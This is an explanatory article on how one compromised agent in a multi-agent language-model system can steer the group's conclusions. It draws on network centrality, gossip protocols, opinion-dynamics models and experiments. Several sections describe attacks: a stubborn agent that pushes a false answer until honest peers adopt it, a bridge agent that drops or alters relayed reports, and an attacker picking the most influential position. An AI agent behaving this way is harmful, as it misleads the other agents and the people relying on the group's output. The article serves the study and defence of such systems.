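# How network position lets one compromised AI agent shape a group's conclusions

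## Agents, messages and networks

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task and exchange messages. Each agent is a language model that keeps some memory and acts on the task. Developers build such groups to plan trips, write software or choose between tools, partly because they hope several agents will catch mistakes that one would miss. The group's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. It matters for security because some agents' messages reach far more of the group than others'.

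*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested how an attacker's place in a network affects six AI agents answering multiple-choice questions. The attacker controlled one agent, which kept defending a wrong answer. Every agent first answered alone, and ten rounds of messages followed. The experiment was run with six different language models, on 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about picking the right software tool. The attack success rate was the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that all the honest agents answer correctly when there is no attacker. The attacker had the same kind of instructions in every arrangement. When it was in the middle and the other five agents heard only it, the rate averaged 0.65. The rate was 0.33 when all six agents could hear each other, and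 0.24 when the attacker was at the edge and could talk only to an honest agent in the middle.

### How a message becomes a premise

A language model produces its output from its context, which is all the text it is given, including its instructions, the question, any documents or tool results, and messages from other agents. In the experiment by Abedini and colleagues, each agent's next prompt contained its neighbours' latest messages and a request to revise its answer. The agent replied with its reasoning, its answer and a probability for each option, and this message went into its neighbours' next prompts. The attacker's text therefore appeared in the same place in the prompt, and in the same format, as the other agents' messages.

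A false statement is harmless if the agent that receives it ignores it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the harmful step as adoption, when the statement becomes a "functional premise" of what the agent writes. Suppose a message falsely claims that a project needs version 2 of a software library. One agent may state the claim as fact in its report, while another may never mention the version but still write code that runs only with it. Both have adopted the claim. The test for the silent case is whether the agent's conclusion would fail if someone removed or negated the claim in its context. An agent that quotes the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it. A search for the false sentence would miss the silent adoption and wrongly count the rejection as adoption.

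Xie and colleagues count messages from other agents as part of an agent's evidence, so even a careful agent instructed to stick to its evidence will stick to a false message unless something else in its context contradicts it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such errors build up when agents hear the same claim repeatedly, which works like social pressure, and when they store unchecked claims and reuse them later. Agents also reword claims as they pass them on, which makes the original writer hard to trace.

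### Gossip

In the six-agent case every message went through one agent. Gossip is a way to do without such a centre. Information spreads by repeated exchanges between neighbours, and nobody broadcasts to the whole group. The procedure has four steps:

1. An agent picks a neighbour, usually at random.
2. The two exchange some of what they hold.
3. One or both update their own state by some rule.
4. All agents repeat this at regular intervals.

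The method comes from databases. In the 1980s Xerox kept copies of a directory of names and network addresses on several hundred servers, and a change at one server had to reach the others. The existing update system was overloading the network. For a part of the directory with copies at 300 sites, a step that re-sent corrected entries to every site could produce 90,000 messages a night. Demers, Greene and colleagues (1987) analysed two randomized methods in *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance*. In "anti-entropy", a server regularly picks another at random, compares databases with it and resolves any differences. In "rumor mongering", a server that has just received a change keeps sending it to randomly chosen servers, and stops once too many of them already have it.

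An exchange can be a push (the server sends what it has), a pull (it requests what it lacks) or both at once. Starting from a single server, a change reaches all $n$ servers in an expected time proportional to the logarithm of $n$. For push, the expected time is $\log_2 n + \ln n$ rounds plus a constant, or about 17 rounds plus the constant for 1,000 servers. Push and pull differ mainly near the end, when few servers remain uninformed. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a server is still uninformed after round $i$. With pull, a server stays uninformed only if it was uninformed before and contacted another uninformed server, so $p_{i+1} = p_i^2$. With push, $p_{i+1}$ is roughly $p_i/e$ once few uninformed servers remain. If 1% of servers are still uninformed, one more round leaves 0.01% with pull and about 0.37% with push.

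This arithmetic is the same whether the information is true or false. When two entries conflicted, the servers kept the one with the later timestamp. That rule makes sense for a company directory, where the newest entry is normally right, but it doesn't protect against a server that deliberately sends false information.

*Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, 2006) studies gossip with a different update rule, averaging. Its example is a network of temperature sensors, each with some random error. When a sensor's clock ticks, it contacts one neighbour and both replace their values with the mean of the two. A sensor at 18 degrees and another at 22 both move to 20. The sum across the network stays the same, so in a connected network all the sensors approach the plain average of the starting values. The graph affects how fast the sensors agree but not the final value. They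 agree faster when the second-largest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the averaging is smaller. A sensor with many neighbours has no more influence on the final value than a remote one. This equal influence depends on both partners moving to the mean in every exchange. If agents listen to each other unequally, some starting opinions count for more than others.

A language model has no fixed update rule of either kind. It reads a message and writes a new answer. How far that answer moves toward the sender's view depends on the model, its instructions and the message.

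### Gossip among language models

In 2025 several researchers proposed gossip for groups of AI agents, mostly because it has no central point whose failure would stop the whole group. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (Habiba and Khan, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which one agent passes a piece of news to two others, and both pass it to a fourth in the next round. If one agent crashes, the news probably still arrives by another route. The paper also cites an example in which news reaches 25,000 agents in 15 rounds when each agent contacts three others per round.

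Habiba and Khan acknowledge that gossip spreads false information "with the same fervor as truth". Their paper is a research agenda with no experiments, and its proposed remedies include cryptographic signatures on messages and a rule that an agent should wait until several peers have reported the same fact. Both have limits. A signature proves who sent a message, but a compromised agent can sign its messages like any other. Several reports are better evidence than one only if they are independent, and honest agents in a gossip network pass on what they hear, so three neighbours may all be repeating one source.

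Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025), in *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, develop the idea into a layered design and claim that knowledge keeps flowing through failures and network splits, even under adversarial conditions. In their example, a factory inspection agent notices a jump in defects at one workstation and marks the news as severe. Within a few rounds, the robot arm slows to 80% of its speed and another agent sends parts elsewhere, without a central controller. Because the design spreads severe alerts faster than routine ones, a compromised inspection agent could quickly slow the factory by marking a false alert as severe. Khan and colleagues state that the design assumes honest, cooperative participants, and that a single malicious agent can influence the whole system's behaviour if nobody validates updates. They mention benchmark results in their introduction,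 but their experimental section contains only a plan for tests.

In the experiments in *Consensus Is All You Need* (Arora, 2025), four models each answer a question, read the others' answers and reasoning, and then decide by majority vote. On a sample of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a group of strong models scored 93.3% against 89.4% for its best member, and a group of weaker models scored 84.2% against 77.3%. (Arora gives the first gain as 4.3 percentage points, but the scores differ by 3.9.) Arora calls the resulting reasoning "robust, resilient, and accurate". The scores support "accurate" but are little evidence for "robust" or "resilient", because no model in either group was trying to mislead the rest. Calling this gossip is also a stretch, since every model reads every other model's answer rather than a random neighbour's.

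Arora describes two more variants without giving separate results for them. In one, a randomly chosen model acts as judge and selects the final answer. In the other, the models form small groups, and each group's leader speaks for it in a final round. Both variants bring back a hub, meaning an agent or shared record whose position lets it influence far more agents than is typical. Rotating the judge, as Arora suggests, limits how often a compromised model serves as judge, but the model still decides the answer whenever it does.

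None of these three proposals includes a test against a hostile agent. They are plausibly robust only to agents that fall silent, where extra routes help. If an agent keeps sending messages and lies, the extra routes also spread its false claims.

### Shapes of networks

A graph defines which agents are neighbours, whether they gossip or report to a centre. Each agent is a dot and each link is a line between two dots, with an arrow if messages travel only one way.

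In a chain, agents are arranged in a row, and each exchanges messages only with its immediate neighbours. Linking the two ends makes a ring. In a star, one central agent is linked to all the others, which are not linked to each other. In a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other.

For large populations, researchers usually generate the graph at random. In a random regular graph, every agent has the same number of links, to agents chosen at random. In a heavy-tailed graph, most agents have few links and a small number have very many. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used both kinds with 10,000 simulated agents. Every agent in their random regular graph had 4 links. In their most uneven heavy-tailed graph, the share of agents with $k$ links fell roughly as $k^{-2.5}$, with a minimum of 4 links and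 a maximum of 100. The average was 8.64, but about half the agents had only 4 or 5 links, while the best-connected 2.5% had 36 or more.

The number of direct links an agent has is its degree. Degree is easy to count, but it misses agents that matter because of where their few links lead. Freeman (1977), in *A Set of Measures of Centrality Based on Betweenness*, proposed to measure how often an agent falls on the shortest paths between others, since that gives it a "potential for control of communication". The betweenness of an agent $v$ is

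$$C_B(v) = \sum_{s \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are two other agents, $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between them, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those paths that run through $v$. If two agents have two equally short routes between them and $v$ is on one, that pair adds one half to $v$'s score. For six agents with two-way links, counting each pair once, the values are:

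| Topology | Links | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 at the ends, 2 elsewhere | 0 at the ends, then 4, then 6 for the middle two |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 5 | 5 in the centre, 1 elsewhere | 10 in the centre, 0 elsewhere |
| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The centre of the star scores highest on both measures. Borgatti and Everett (2006) recount in *A Graph-theoretic Perspective on Centrality* that Freeman noticed this in 1979, and that it also holds for closeness, a measure of how short an agent's paths to all the others are. In other graphs the measures can disagree. In the complete graph, every agent has the highest possible degree but a betweenness of zero, because every pair is directly linked. A bridge can have few links but high betweenness. For example, a network might have two teams of three agents, with every agent linked to its teammates, and a seventh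 agent with one link to each team. The seventh agent has only two links, as few as any agent in the network. But all nine pairs with one agent in each team depend on it, so its betweenness is 9, the highest in the network.

Betweenness assumes that messages take the shortest route. This is a fair description of a chain of agents handing work along, but messages spread by gossip can take longer routes. Under gossip, an agent's betweenness is therefore only a rough guide to how much information passes through it.

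### What the attacker controls

A compromised agent is one that an attacker steers, or that carries a planted falsehood, while the other agents treat it as a normal peer. The attacker controls only what this agent writes. In the version by Abedini and colleagues, the attacker cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions, add or remove links, or send messages out of turn. It also does not know the honest agents' instructions or starting beliefs, and it cannot see the layout of the whole network. Its model is no more capable than theirs. These limits make the setup useful for studying position, because they leave the attacker little besides persuasion and its place in the network.

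Some researchers assume a more capable attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing for components that may fail in any way. A Byzantine agent can tell different neighbours different things. The definition also covers agents that follow the rules but are wrong, because honest agents cannot distinguish a mistake from an attack.

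Researchers also define a successful attack in different ways. Abedini and colleagues study shifts in opinion. In their model, honest agents assign probabilities to the possible answers, messages change those probabilities, and some agents end up choosing a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues track the spread of one false claim, which each agent has or has not adopted at any moment. They define false consensus as the average probability of adoption across the group rising above a set threshold and staying there for several consecutive rounds.

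Passaro and colleagues study how a committed minority can overturn a convention. Pairs of agents try to say the same word out of two possible ones, neither of which is more correct. Once the whole population has settled on one word, the researchers add committed agents that always say the other. They then look for the smallest fraction of committed agents that flips the population in at least half of the runs. This critical fraction measures how many attackers are needed, so it can't be compared with the 0.65 from the six-agent star, which measures how many honest agents gave in to one attacker.

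An attacker can also do damage without achieving any of these. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that committed agents mostly failed to win the others over and instead kept them from agreeing at all. The choice of graph made hardly any difference in its experiments.

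## How repeated averaging gives some agents more weight

When two sensors in a gossip network both move to the mean of their values, neither gains influence from its position. Most exchanges between agents are less even. Besides its own opinion, an agent with one neighbour considers only that neighbour's, while an agent with twenty neighbours divides its attention among them. The DeGroot model, which goes back largely to work by the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974, describes what happens when agents keep averaging in this uneven way. It gives each agent's exact influence weight, which is the share of the group's final opinion that comes from that agent's starting opinion.

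### The DeGroot model

Each agent $i$ holds an opinion $x_i$, such as the probability it gives to some claim. In every round it replaces this number with a weighted average of the opinions it listens to, which may include its own. The matrix $W$ holds the weights. Its entry $W_{ij}$ is the share of agent $i$'s attention that goes to agent $j$, and each row adds up to 1. The whole model is then one line:

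$$x(t+1) = W x(t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x(t) = W^t x(0)$$

The agents end up agreeing if two conditions hold. First, every agent must be able to influence every other, at least through intermediaries. Second, opinions must not cycle. For example, two agents that each adopt the other's opinion completely will swap opinions forever. If the first condition holds, one agent that keeps some weight on its own opinion is enough to satisfy the second. Golub and Jackson (2010) explain in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* why agreement follows. At least one agent with the lowest opinion listens to an agent with a higher one, and at least one with the highest listens to an agent with a lower one, so the gap between the extremes shrinks over time.

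The opinion they agree on is a weighted average of the starting opinions, $\sum_i s_i x_i(0)$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s influence weight. To find the weights, suppose somebody starts watching the discussion one round late. The opinions at that point are $Wx(0)$ instead of $x(0)$, but the group is heading for the same final opinion. So $s\,x(0) = s\,W x(0)$ for any starting opinions at all, which is only possible if

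$$s = sW, \qquad \text{or for a single agent,} \qquad s_j = \sum_i s_i W_{ij}$$

The vector $s$ is the left eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries sum to 1. An agent's weight depends on which agents listen to it, how closely they listen, and how much weight those agents have. Google's PageRank applies a closely related calculation to links between web pages.

One of Golub and Jackson's examples has three agents. Agent 1 splits its attention equally between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 listens only to agent 1, and agent 3 listens only to agent 2. Their weights are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, respectively. Agents 1 and 3 have one listener each, but agent 1 has twice agent 3's weight because agent 2 gives agent 1 its full attention, while agent 1 gives agent 3 only half. If agent 1 starts out 90% confident in a claim and the other two start at 40%, all three end at 60%.

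The weights are much easier to find when links run both ways and each agent splits its attention equally among its neighbours. An agent's weight is then its degree divided by the sum of all degrees:

$$s_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_k d_k}$$

This formula satisfies the eigenvector equation because a neighbour's weight grows in proportion to its number of links, but is divided equally among that same number of agents. Each neighbour therefore contributes $1/\sum_k d_k$, so an agent with twice as many neighbours has twice the weight.

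The formula still holds if every agent also puts the same share of weight on its own opinion. If these shares differ, an agent that puts a share $a_i$ on its own opinion has a weight proportional to $d_i/(1-a_i)$. An agent that keeps 80% therefore has twice the weight of an equally connected agent that keeps 60%. An agent that never changes its opinion ($a_i = 1$) would have all the weight, so it is a separate case.

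### When a large group gets the right answer

If each agent starts with an estimate that is right on average but contains some independent random error, the errors nearly cancel in a large group, so a plain average lands close to the truth. Golub and Jackson called a network wise if the DeGroot process does as well as this. They proved that a growing network is wise if and only if its largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

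Each agent's starting error enters the final opinion multiplied by that agent's weight. If one agent's weight stays at 10% no matter how large the group becomes, a tenth of its error always remains in the final opinion.

With two-way links and equal attention, the condition is that the highest degree becomes negligible compared with the sum of all degrees. A ring meets this condition because each of its $n$ agents has weight $1/n$. A star does not, because its centre has half of all the link ends and therefore half the weight, however many agents there are. This assumes that the agents keep some weight on their own opinions, since otherwise the opinions in a star cycle. Uneven networks can still meet the condition. In the most uneven graph that Passaro and colleagues used, an agent with the maximum of 100 links would have a weight of about 0.12%, which is almost twelve times the average but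 still very little.

A small group can also jointly hold too much weight. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it pays it some attention, directly or through others. They prove that a network cannot be wise if, as it grows, a prominent group stays small and the attention it receives stays above some fixed level. If every outsider directly gives the group at least a share $\alpha$ of its attention, the eigenvector equation implies that the group's total weight is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. Three agents that together receive 10% of every other agent's attention therefore hold at least 9% of the weight in the final opinion, even in a network of a million agents.

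If a compromised agent starts with a false opinion and then averages like everyone else, it shifts the group's conclusion by its weight times the size of the lie, which is tiny in a large wise network. But the theorem covers only individual agents, and an attacker who controls 10% of the agents in a ring holds 10% of the total weight, however small each agent's share is. The theorem also assumes that the agents' errors are independent and zero on average. Copies of one language model are likely to violate this, and any bias they share will remain in their average.

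### Pull on opinion and control over messages

Averaging weight and betweenness can rank the same agents in opposite orders. For example, a larger version of the earlier bridge network has two fully linked groups of four agents and a ninth agent, B, linked to one member of each group. The two members linked to B are the connectors. The network has 14 links, so the degrees add up to 28. By coincidence, there are also 28 possible pairs among the eight agents other than the one being measured.

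| Agent | Degree | Betweenness (out of 28 pairs) | Influence weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 16 | 2/28, about 7% |
| Each connector | 4 | 15 | 4/28, about 14% |
| Each of the other six | 3 | 0 | 3/28, about 11% |

As in the smaller network, the bridge, B, has the highest betweenness. But it has the lowest influence weight, below even the six agents with zero betweenness. Each connector has twice B's weight and only slightly less betweenness, because its three groupmates can reach B and the four agents beyond only through it.

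Suppose eight honest agents each give a false claim a probability of 20%, and one compromised agent starts at 100% and then averages normally. The group settles at about 26% if the compromised agent is B and about 31% if it is a connector. An attacker who controls only the agent's starting estimate should therefore prefer compromising a connector over B.

An attacker who wants to control what one group learns about the other should prefer B. If B goes silent, the groups can no longer exchange information, and each settles on its own average. If B's job is to forward reports, it can drop or alter every report that passes between the groups. A compromised connector can do nearly as much, but it cannot intercept what B tells the other group.

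Betweenness measures an agent's control over what is relayed between other agents, while averaging weight measures its influence on the group's opinion. Which measure matters depends on what the compromised agent does. *Centrality and network flow* argues that each centrality measure assumes something about how traffic moves through a network. A team that protects its agents in order of betweenness is assuming that the danger comes from how a compromised agent forwards messages.

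B can also gain weight by being slow to change its mind. If all nine agents put half their weight on their own opinions, B's influence weight stays at 7%. If B alone raises the weight on its own opinion to 90%, its influence weight rises to about 28%, the highest in the network. B's number of links stays the same, so a ranking of agents by degree would not show the change.

### A test with people

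*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of coins in a photograph or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. The researchers placed 1,040 participants in networks of 40, and another 320 worked alone as a control. Everyone in the 13 decentralized networks had four neighbours. The 13 centralized networks were stars, with one randomly chosen person linked to the other 39.

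Participants first gave an estimate on their own. Then, twice, they saw the average of their neighbours' estimates and could revise their own. They earned more for more accurate answers. Nobody knew the shape of the network, so the people at the edge of a star did not know that the average they saw was one person's estimate, or that everyone else at the edge saw the same number. Any extra influence the central person had therefore came from position alone.

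Becker and colleagues measured error in standard deviations of the first-round answers. In the decentralized networks, the average error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62, with error falling in 12 of the 13 trials. In the control groups, the average fell only from 0.69 to 0.68.

In the star networks, the outcome depended on the central person's first estimate. If it pulled the group's mean toward the truth, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. If it pulled the mean away, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The central person could help even with an estimate less accurate than the group's mean. For example, if the truth is 100 and the mean is 90, a central estimate of 120 still pulls the mean toward the truth. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018), a dissertation that contains a version of the same study, reports a correlation of 0.92 between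 how far the central person's first estimate lay from the group's mean and how far the mean then moved. Across all trials, the star networks did not reliably improve or worsen.

The averaging model describes most of the individual behaviour too. In more than 80% of revisions, people moved to a point between their own previous answer and their neighbours' average, or stayed put. In most of the rest, they either moved away from their neighbours' average or overshot it. People who fitted the model gave their own answer an average weight of 0.63 in the first revision and 0.74 in the second. If everyone in a star had used exactly these weights, the central person's first estimate would have made up about 44% of the group's mean after two revisions, close to the 50% that the model gives in the long run.

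Becker and colleagues found that a group's mean estimate improved even when everyone had four neighbours, so differences in degree can't explain the improvement. If everyone had also been equally stubborn, averaging should have left the mean unchanged. But people with better first estimates revised less, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours, and this gave them more influence. A compromised agent would gain influence in the same way by holding firmly to a wrong answer.

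Later work found that centralization sometimes makes groups more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. They found that centralized influence reduced error on questions where the first estimates had a long tail, with most people guessing low and a few guessing far too high. Those few guesses raise the plain mean, but a randomly chosen central person is rarely someone who made one. This argument is sound for honest groups, but it assumes that the central position is filled at random. An attacker who can choose which agent to compromise will pick the central one and make it give an extreme estimate.

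### Tests with language models

Language models don't compute averages, so whether the averaging model describes them has to be tested. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. Twenty agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, discussed a debatable topic such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work for 80 rounds. Each started for, against or neutral. The researchers instructed "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 80% and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 60%, and told both to split the rest equally among their neighbours. A second language model scored the stance of every message, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

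The agents' opinions converged. Across 315 runs, the final standard deviation of their opinions averaged 0.083. In the Bitcoin runs, it had started at around 0.4. Another 108 runs, whose instructions gave no numerical weights, ended with more disagreement, at a standard deviation of 0.165.

But the agents did not converge on the opinion the model predicts. Forecasts of the final opinions based on the influence weights had a root-mean-square error of 0.32 on a scale 1 unit long. When the researchers sorted outcomes into for, neutral and against, the forecasts were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only two categories, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

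Yazici and colleagues ran 150 discussions on Bitcoin and veganism, each starting with a large majority on one side. The topic influenced the outcome more than the starting opinions did. Groups that started against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that started in favour could turn against it. In the veganism discussions, opinion drifted toward approval. The drift probably comes from the model's training, which gives all twenty agents the same leaning before the discussion starts.

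This is strong evidence against the forecast of the final opinion, but weaker evidence about whether central agents have more influence. The researchers assigned starting stances at random in equal proportions, so a weighted average of twenty of them is usually close to neutral whatever the weights are. A shared drift toward one side would make that forecast wrong even if central agents had more influence. The graphs were random networks, rings and complete graphs, and none was built around a hub.

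The model did much better on speed. In theory, the time it takes disagreement to halve is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln |\lambda_2|}$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of $W$ in absolute value. Across 110 runs on graphs with different eigenvalues, the measured halving times closely matched this curve. The two-group network shows what the formula means in practice. If its agents put no weight on their own opinions, $\lambda_2$ is about 0.93 and disagreement takes about ten rounds to halve, because everything has to pass through B. If all nine agents were linked directly, disagreement would fall by seven-eighths in every round.

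In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents discuss an invented person called Noah to reduce the role of prior knowledge. Five copies of one model, each with a different starting stance, talked for 20 rounds. The researchers then fitted the matrix $W$ that best described the conversation. The fit was nearly perfect for DeepSeek V3, with a sum of residuals of 0.0087, and worst for Mistral Large, at 1.10. Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 fell in between.

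These fits are a less demanding test than the one by Yazici et al., because He et al. chose the weights after seeing the conversation. A good fit therefore shows that some set of weights describes the conversation, but gives little evidence about whether anyone could have predicted those weights from the graph. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that models behave more like averagers when they have no view of their own.

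A third experiment found behaviour that no set of averaging weights can produce. Repeated averaging can never raise an agent's probability for an answer above the highest probability any agent started with. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose a disease from its symptoms, with each agent reading one neighbour's answer over five rounds of revision. They ran 30 discussions with each of three models. In one Llama-3.1-70B discussion, the probability of the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value.

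Small overshoots were common in all three models, but large ones occurred mostly with Llama. An agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77% of the Llama runs, 27% of the gpt-oss-20b runs and 23% of the Qwen3-32B runs. It rose more than 0.02 above that value in about 75% of runs for each model. Although the Llama groups had the most large overshoots, they settled on the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two.

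Pokharel and Dantu explain the overshoot with a hidden anchor, an internal belief $b_i$ that keeps pulling agent $i$ whatever its neighbours write:

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) - \alpha \sum_{j} \big(x_i(k) - x_j(k)\big) - \beta_i \big(x_i(k) - b_i\big)$$

The sum runs over the agent's neighbours, $\alpha$ sets the pull toward them, and $\beta_i$ sets the pull toward the anchor. When $\beta_i = 0$, the update is ordinary averaging. If the anchor is higher than every starting opinion, the agents' opinions can rise above the highest starting opinion.

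To check that the anchor wasn't just a flexible way to fit noise, the researchers estimated it from some runs and used it to predict the changes in others. For Llama, it explained 44% of the variation in unseen runs, compared with about 5% for averaging. For Qwen it did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss it did far worse. The researchers describe the hidden anchor as nearly limited to one model on this benchmark. They inferred it from the agents' answers, without looking inside the models.

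The overshoot could also occur because agents treat agreement as new evidence. An agent at 60% that reads a neighbour also at 60% might become more confident, as a person does when a second doctor gives the same diagnosis. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from anchoring, but the two have different implications for security. An anchor would pull honest agents toward their own prior belief, which often helps against a planted falsehood. Agents that grow more confident with every agreeing message would amplify a falsehood once a few of them had accepted it.

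The DeGroot model's link between the graph and the speed of agreement holds, at least for the one AI model that Yazici and colleagues tested at scale. It gives a defender a rough idea of how many rounds there are before a group settles. The DeGroot model's ranking of positions by influence is plausible but less well tested. It fits the experiment by Abedini and colleagues, in which the attacker did far better at the centre of a star than at its edge, though that attacker never changed its answer and so wasn't averaging. In groups that mix AI models, the attention an agent gets may also depend on which model it runs on, and degree doesn't measure that.

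A compromised agent with a weight of 14% will probably move the group less than 14% of the way to its own opinion if the honest agents' training leans against that opinion, and more if it leans toward it, so the percentages are not reliable forecasts. Position should therefore matter most on questions where the models have no strong view of their own, such as the details of a company's internal project. Honest agents are also least able to notice false claims on those questions.

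## What one agent that never yields can do

An agent's influence weight grows as it puts more weight on its own opinion, and the averaging formula stops working for an agent that puts all its weight there. Such an agent, called stubborn, never changes its opinion, whatever its peers say. If all the others keep averaging, the whole group eventually adopts the stubborn agent's opinion. In the nine-agent network with two groups and a bridge, B has about 7% of the influence weight when it averages like everyone else, but 100% if it never changes its opinion. Any of the six agents whose betweenness is zero would also have 100% if it were the stubborn one.

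### Why everyone gives in

Suppose the stubborn agent gives a false claim a probability of 1, and call the distance between 1 and an agent's opinion that agent's gap. Each round, every other agent's new gap is a weighted average of the gaps of the agents it listens to, which may include itself. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the largest gap in the group never grows. The stubborn agent's gap is always zero, which lowers the average of every agent that listens to it, then of the agents that listen to those, and so on. In a connected group of $n$ agents, the effect reaches everyone within $n-1$ rounds. The largest gap therefore shrinks by at least some fixed fraction every $n-1$ rounds, so it approaches zero.

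*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) explains the same result with a random walk. The walk starts at any agent late in the discussion and traces its opinion back one round at a time. At each step it moves to one of the agents that the current agent listened to, with probabilities equal to the weights. The walk may stay among the honest agents for a long time, but once it reaches the stubborn agent it stays there, because the stubborn agent listens only to itself. In a connected network the walk eventually reaches the stubborn agent with probability 1, so the honest agents' starting opinions contribute nothing to the final opinion.

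Neither argument depends on how many links the stubborn agent has, how competent it is or how much its neighbours trust it, as long as they give its opinion some weight. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) derives the result from a game between neighbours, and adds that several stubborn agents with the same opinion have the same effect as one. *On the Impact of Random Actions on Opinion Dynamics* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2020) proves it under weaker assumptions than earlier work and extends it to agents whose opinions are random yes-or-no values. That version is somewhat closer to language models, which usually state an answer rather than a probability.

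Stubborn agents that disagree with each other prevent a consensus. In one of Proskurnikov and Tempo's examples, an agent that gives equal weight to itself and to two stubborn neighbours settles exactly halfway between them. Under gossip, stubborn agents may cause lasting disagreement and keep opinions fluctuating, as Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) find in their model in *Opinion Fluctuations and Disagreement in Social Networks*.

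An honest stubborn agent can therefore prevent a complete takeover. Suppose one agent in a complete graph reports only what a trusted database contains, and another is a stubborn attacker. If the remaining agents give equal weight to all their neighbours, their views end up halfway between the two. But an honest agent that is stubborn about a mistake does as much damage as an attacker.

Position doesn't affect where a fully yielding group ends up, but it strongly affects how fast the group gets there. Take six agents, of which one is a stubborn attacker. The five honest agents start with the same opinion, put half their weight on their own current opinion and split the rest equally among their neighbours. The averaging model then gives:

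| Attacker's place | Rounds for the gap to halve | Distance the average honest agent covers in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 1 | 99.9% |
| Complete graph | 6.6 | 65% |
| Edge of a star | 12.8 | 40% |

An attacker at the edge reaches only the central agent, which gives the attacker's opinion 10% of its total weight. The other honest agents receive the false opinion only through the central agent, and until their own opinions shift, they keep pulling the central agent's opinion back towards theirs. Real discussions usually end after a few rounds, so an attacker at the edge may run out of time even when no honest agent would resist indefinitely.

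### Attachment to a prior belief

Complete agreement is rare in real groups. The psychologist Robert Abelson pointed out in 1964 that a very broad class of models predicts it anyway, and asked what assumptions a model would need to explain lasting disagreement. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's answer, in 1990, was that people keep some attachment to their initial beliefs. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that, unlike many models of opinion, Friedkin and Johnsen's has experimental support from small and medium-sized groups.

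Abedini and colleagues apply the Friedkin-Johnsen model to language models in this form:

$$x_i(t+1) = \gamma_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i\, x_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\, x_j(t)\Big]$$

- $x_i(0)$ is agent $i$'s prior belief, the opinion it forms before hearing any peer.
- $\gamma_i$ is its stubbornness, the weight it gives to that prior belief in every round.
- $\alpha_i$ is its peer resistance. Of the weight left over after the prior belief, this share goes to its current opinion.
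- $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention to peers that goes to agent $j$. These shares add up to 1.

If every $\gamma_i$ is zero, this is the DeGroot model again. The attacker has $\gamma = 1$, so it repeats its starting opinion forever.

Stubbornness and peer resistance both slow an agent down, but peer resistance alone gives no lasting protection. An agent with high $\alpha$ and no $\gamma$ changes its mind slowly, and each small change becomes part of the current opinion that it then holds on to. An agent with some $\gamma$ returns to its original belief in every round. Once opinions stop changing, each agent's opinion is a mixture of its own prior belief and its neighbours' opinions:

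$$x_i = (1-\psi_i)\,x_i(0) + \psi_i \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \psi_i = \frac{(1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)}{1-(1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i}$$

The weight $\psi$ is the agent's susceptibility. For example, an agent with $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 25% of its weight to its prior belief in each round, 37.5% to its current opinion and 37.5% to its peers. Its susceptibility is 0.6, higher than the 0.375 it gives its peers in each round, because its current opinion already reflects what they told it in earlier rounds. Suppose it starts out assigning a false claim a probability of 10%, and all its peers stay at 100%. It moves to about 44% after one round and levels off at 64%.

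Raising this agent's $\alpha$ to 0.9 lowers its susceptibility to 0.23. With $\gamma = 0$, the same change would leave susceptibility at 1. Telling agents to be cautious about changing their minds should therefore work much better if they also keep returning to their original answer or evidence.

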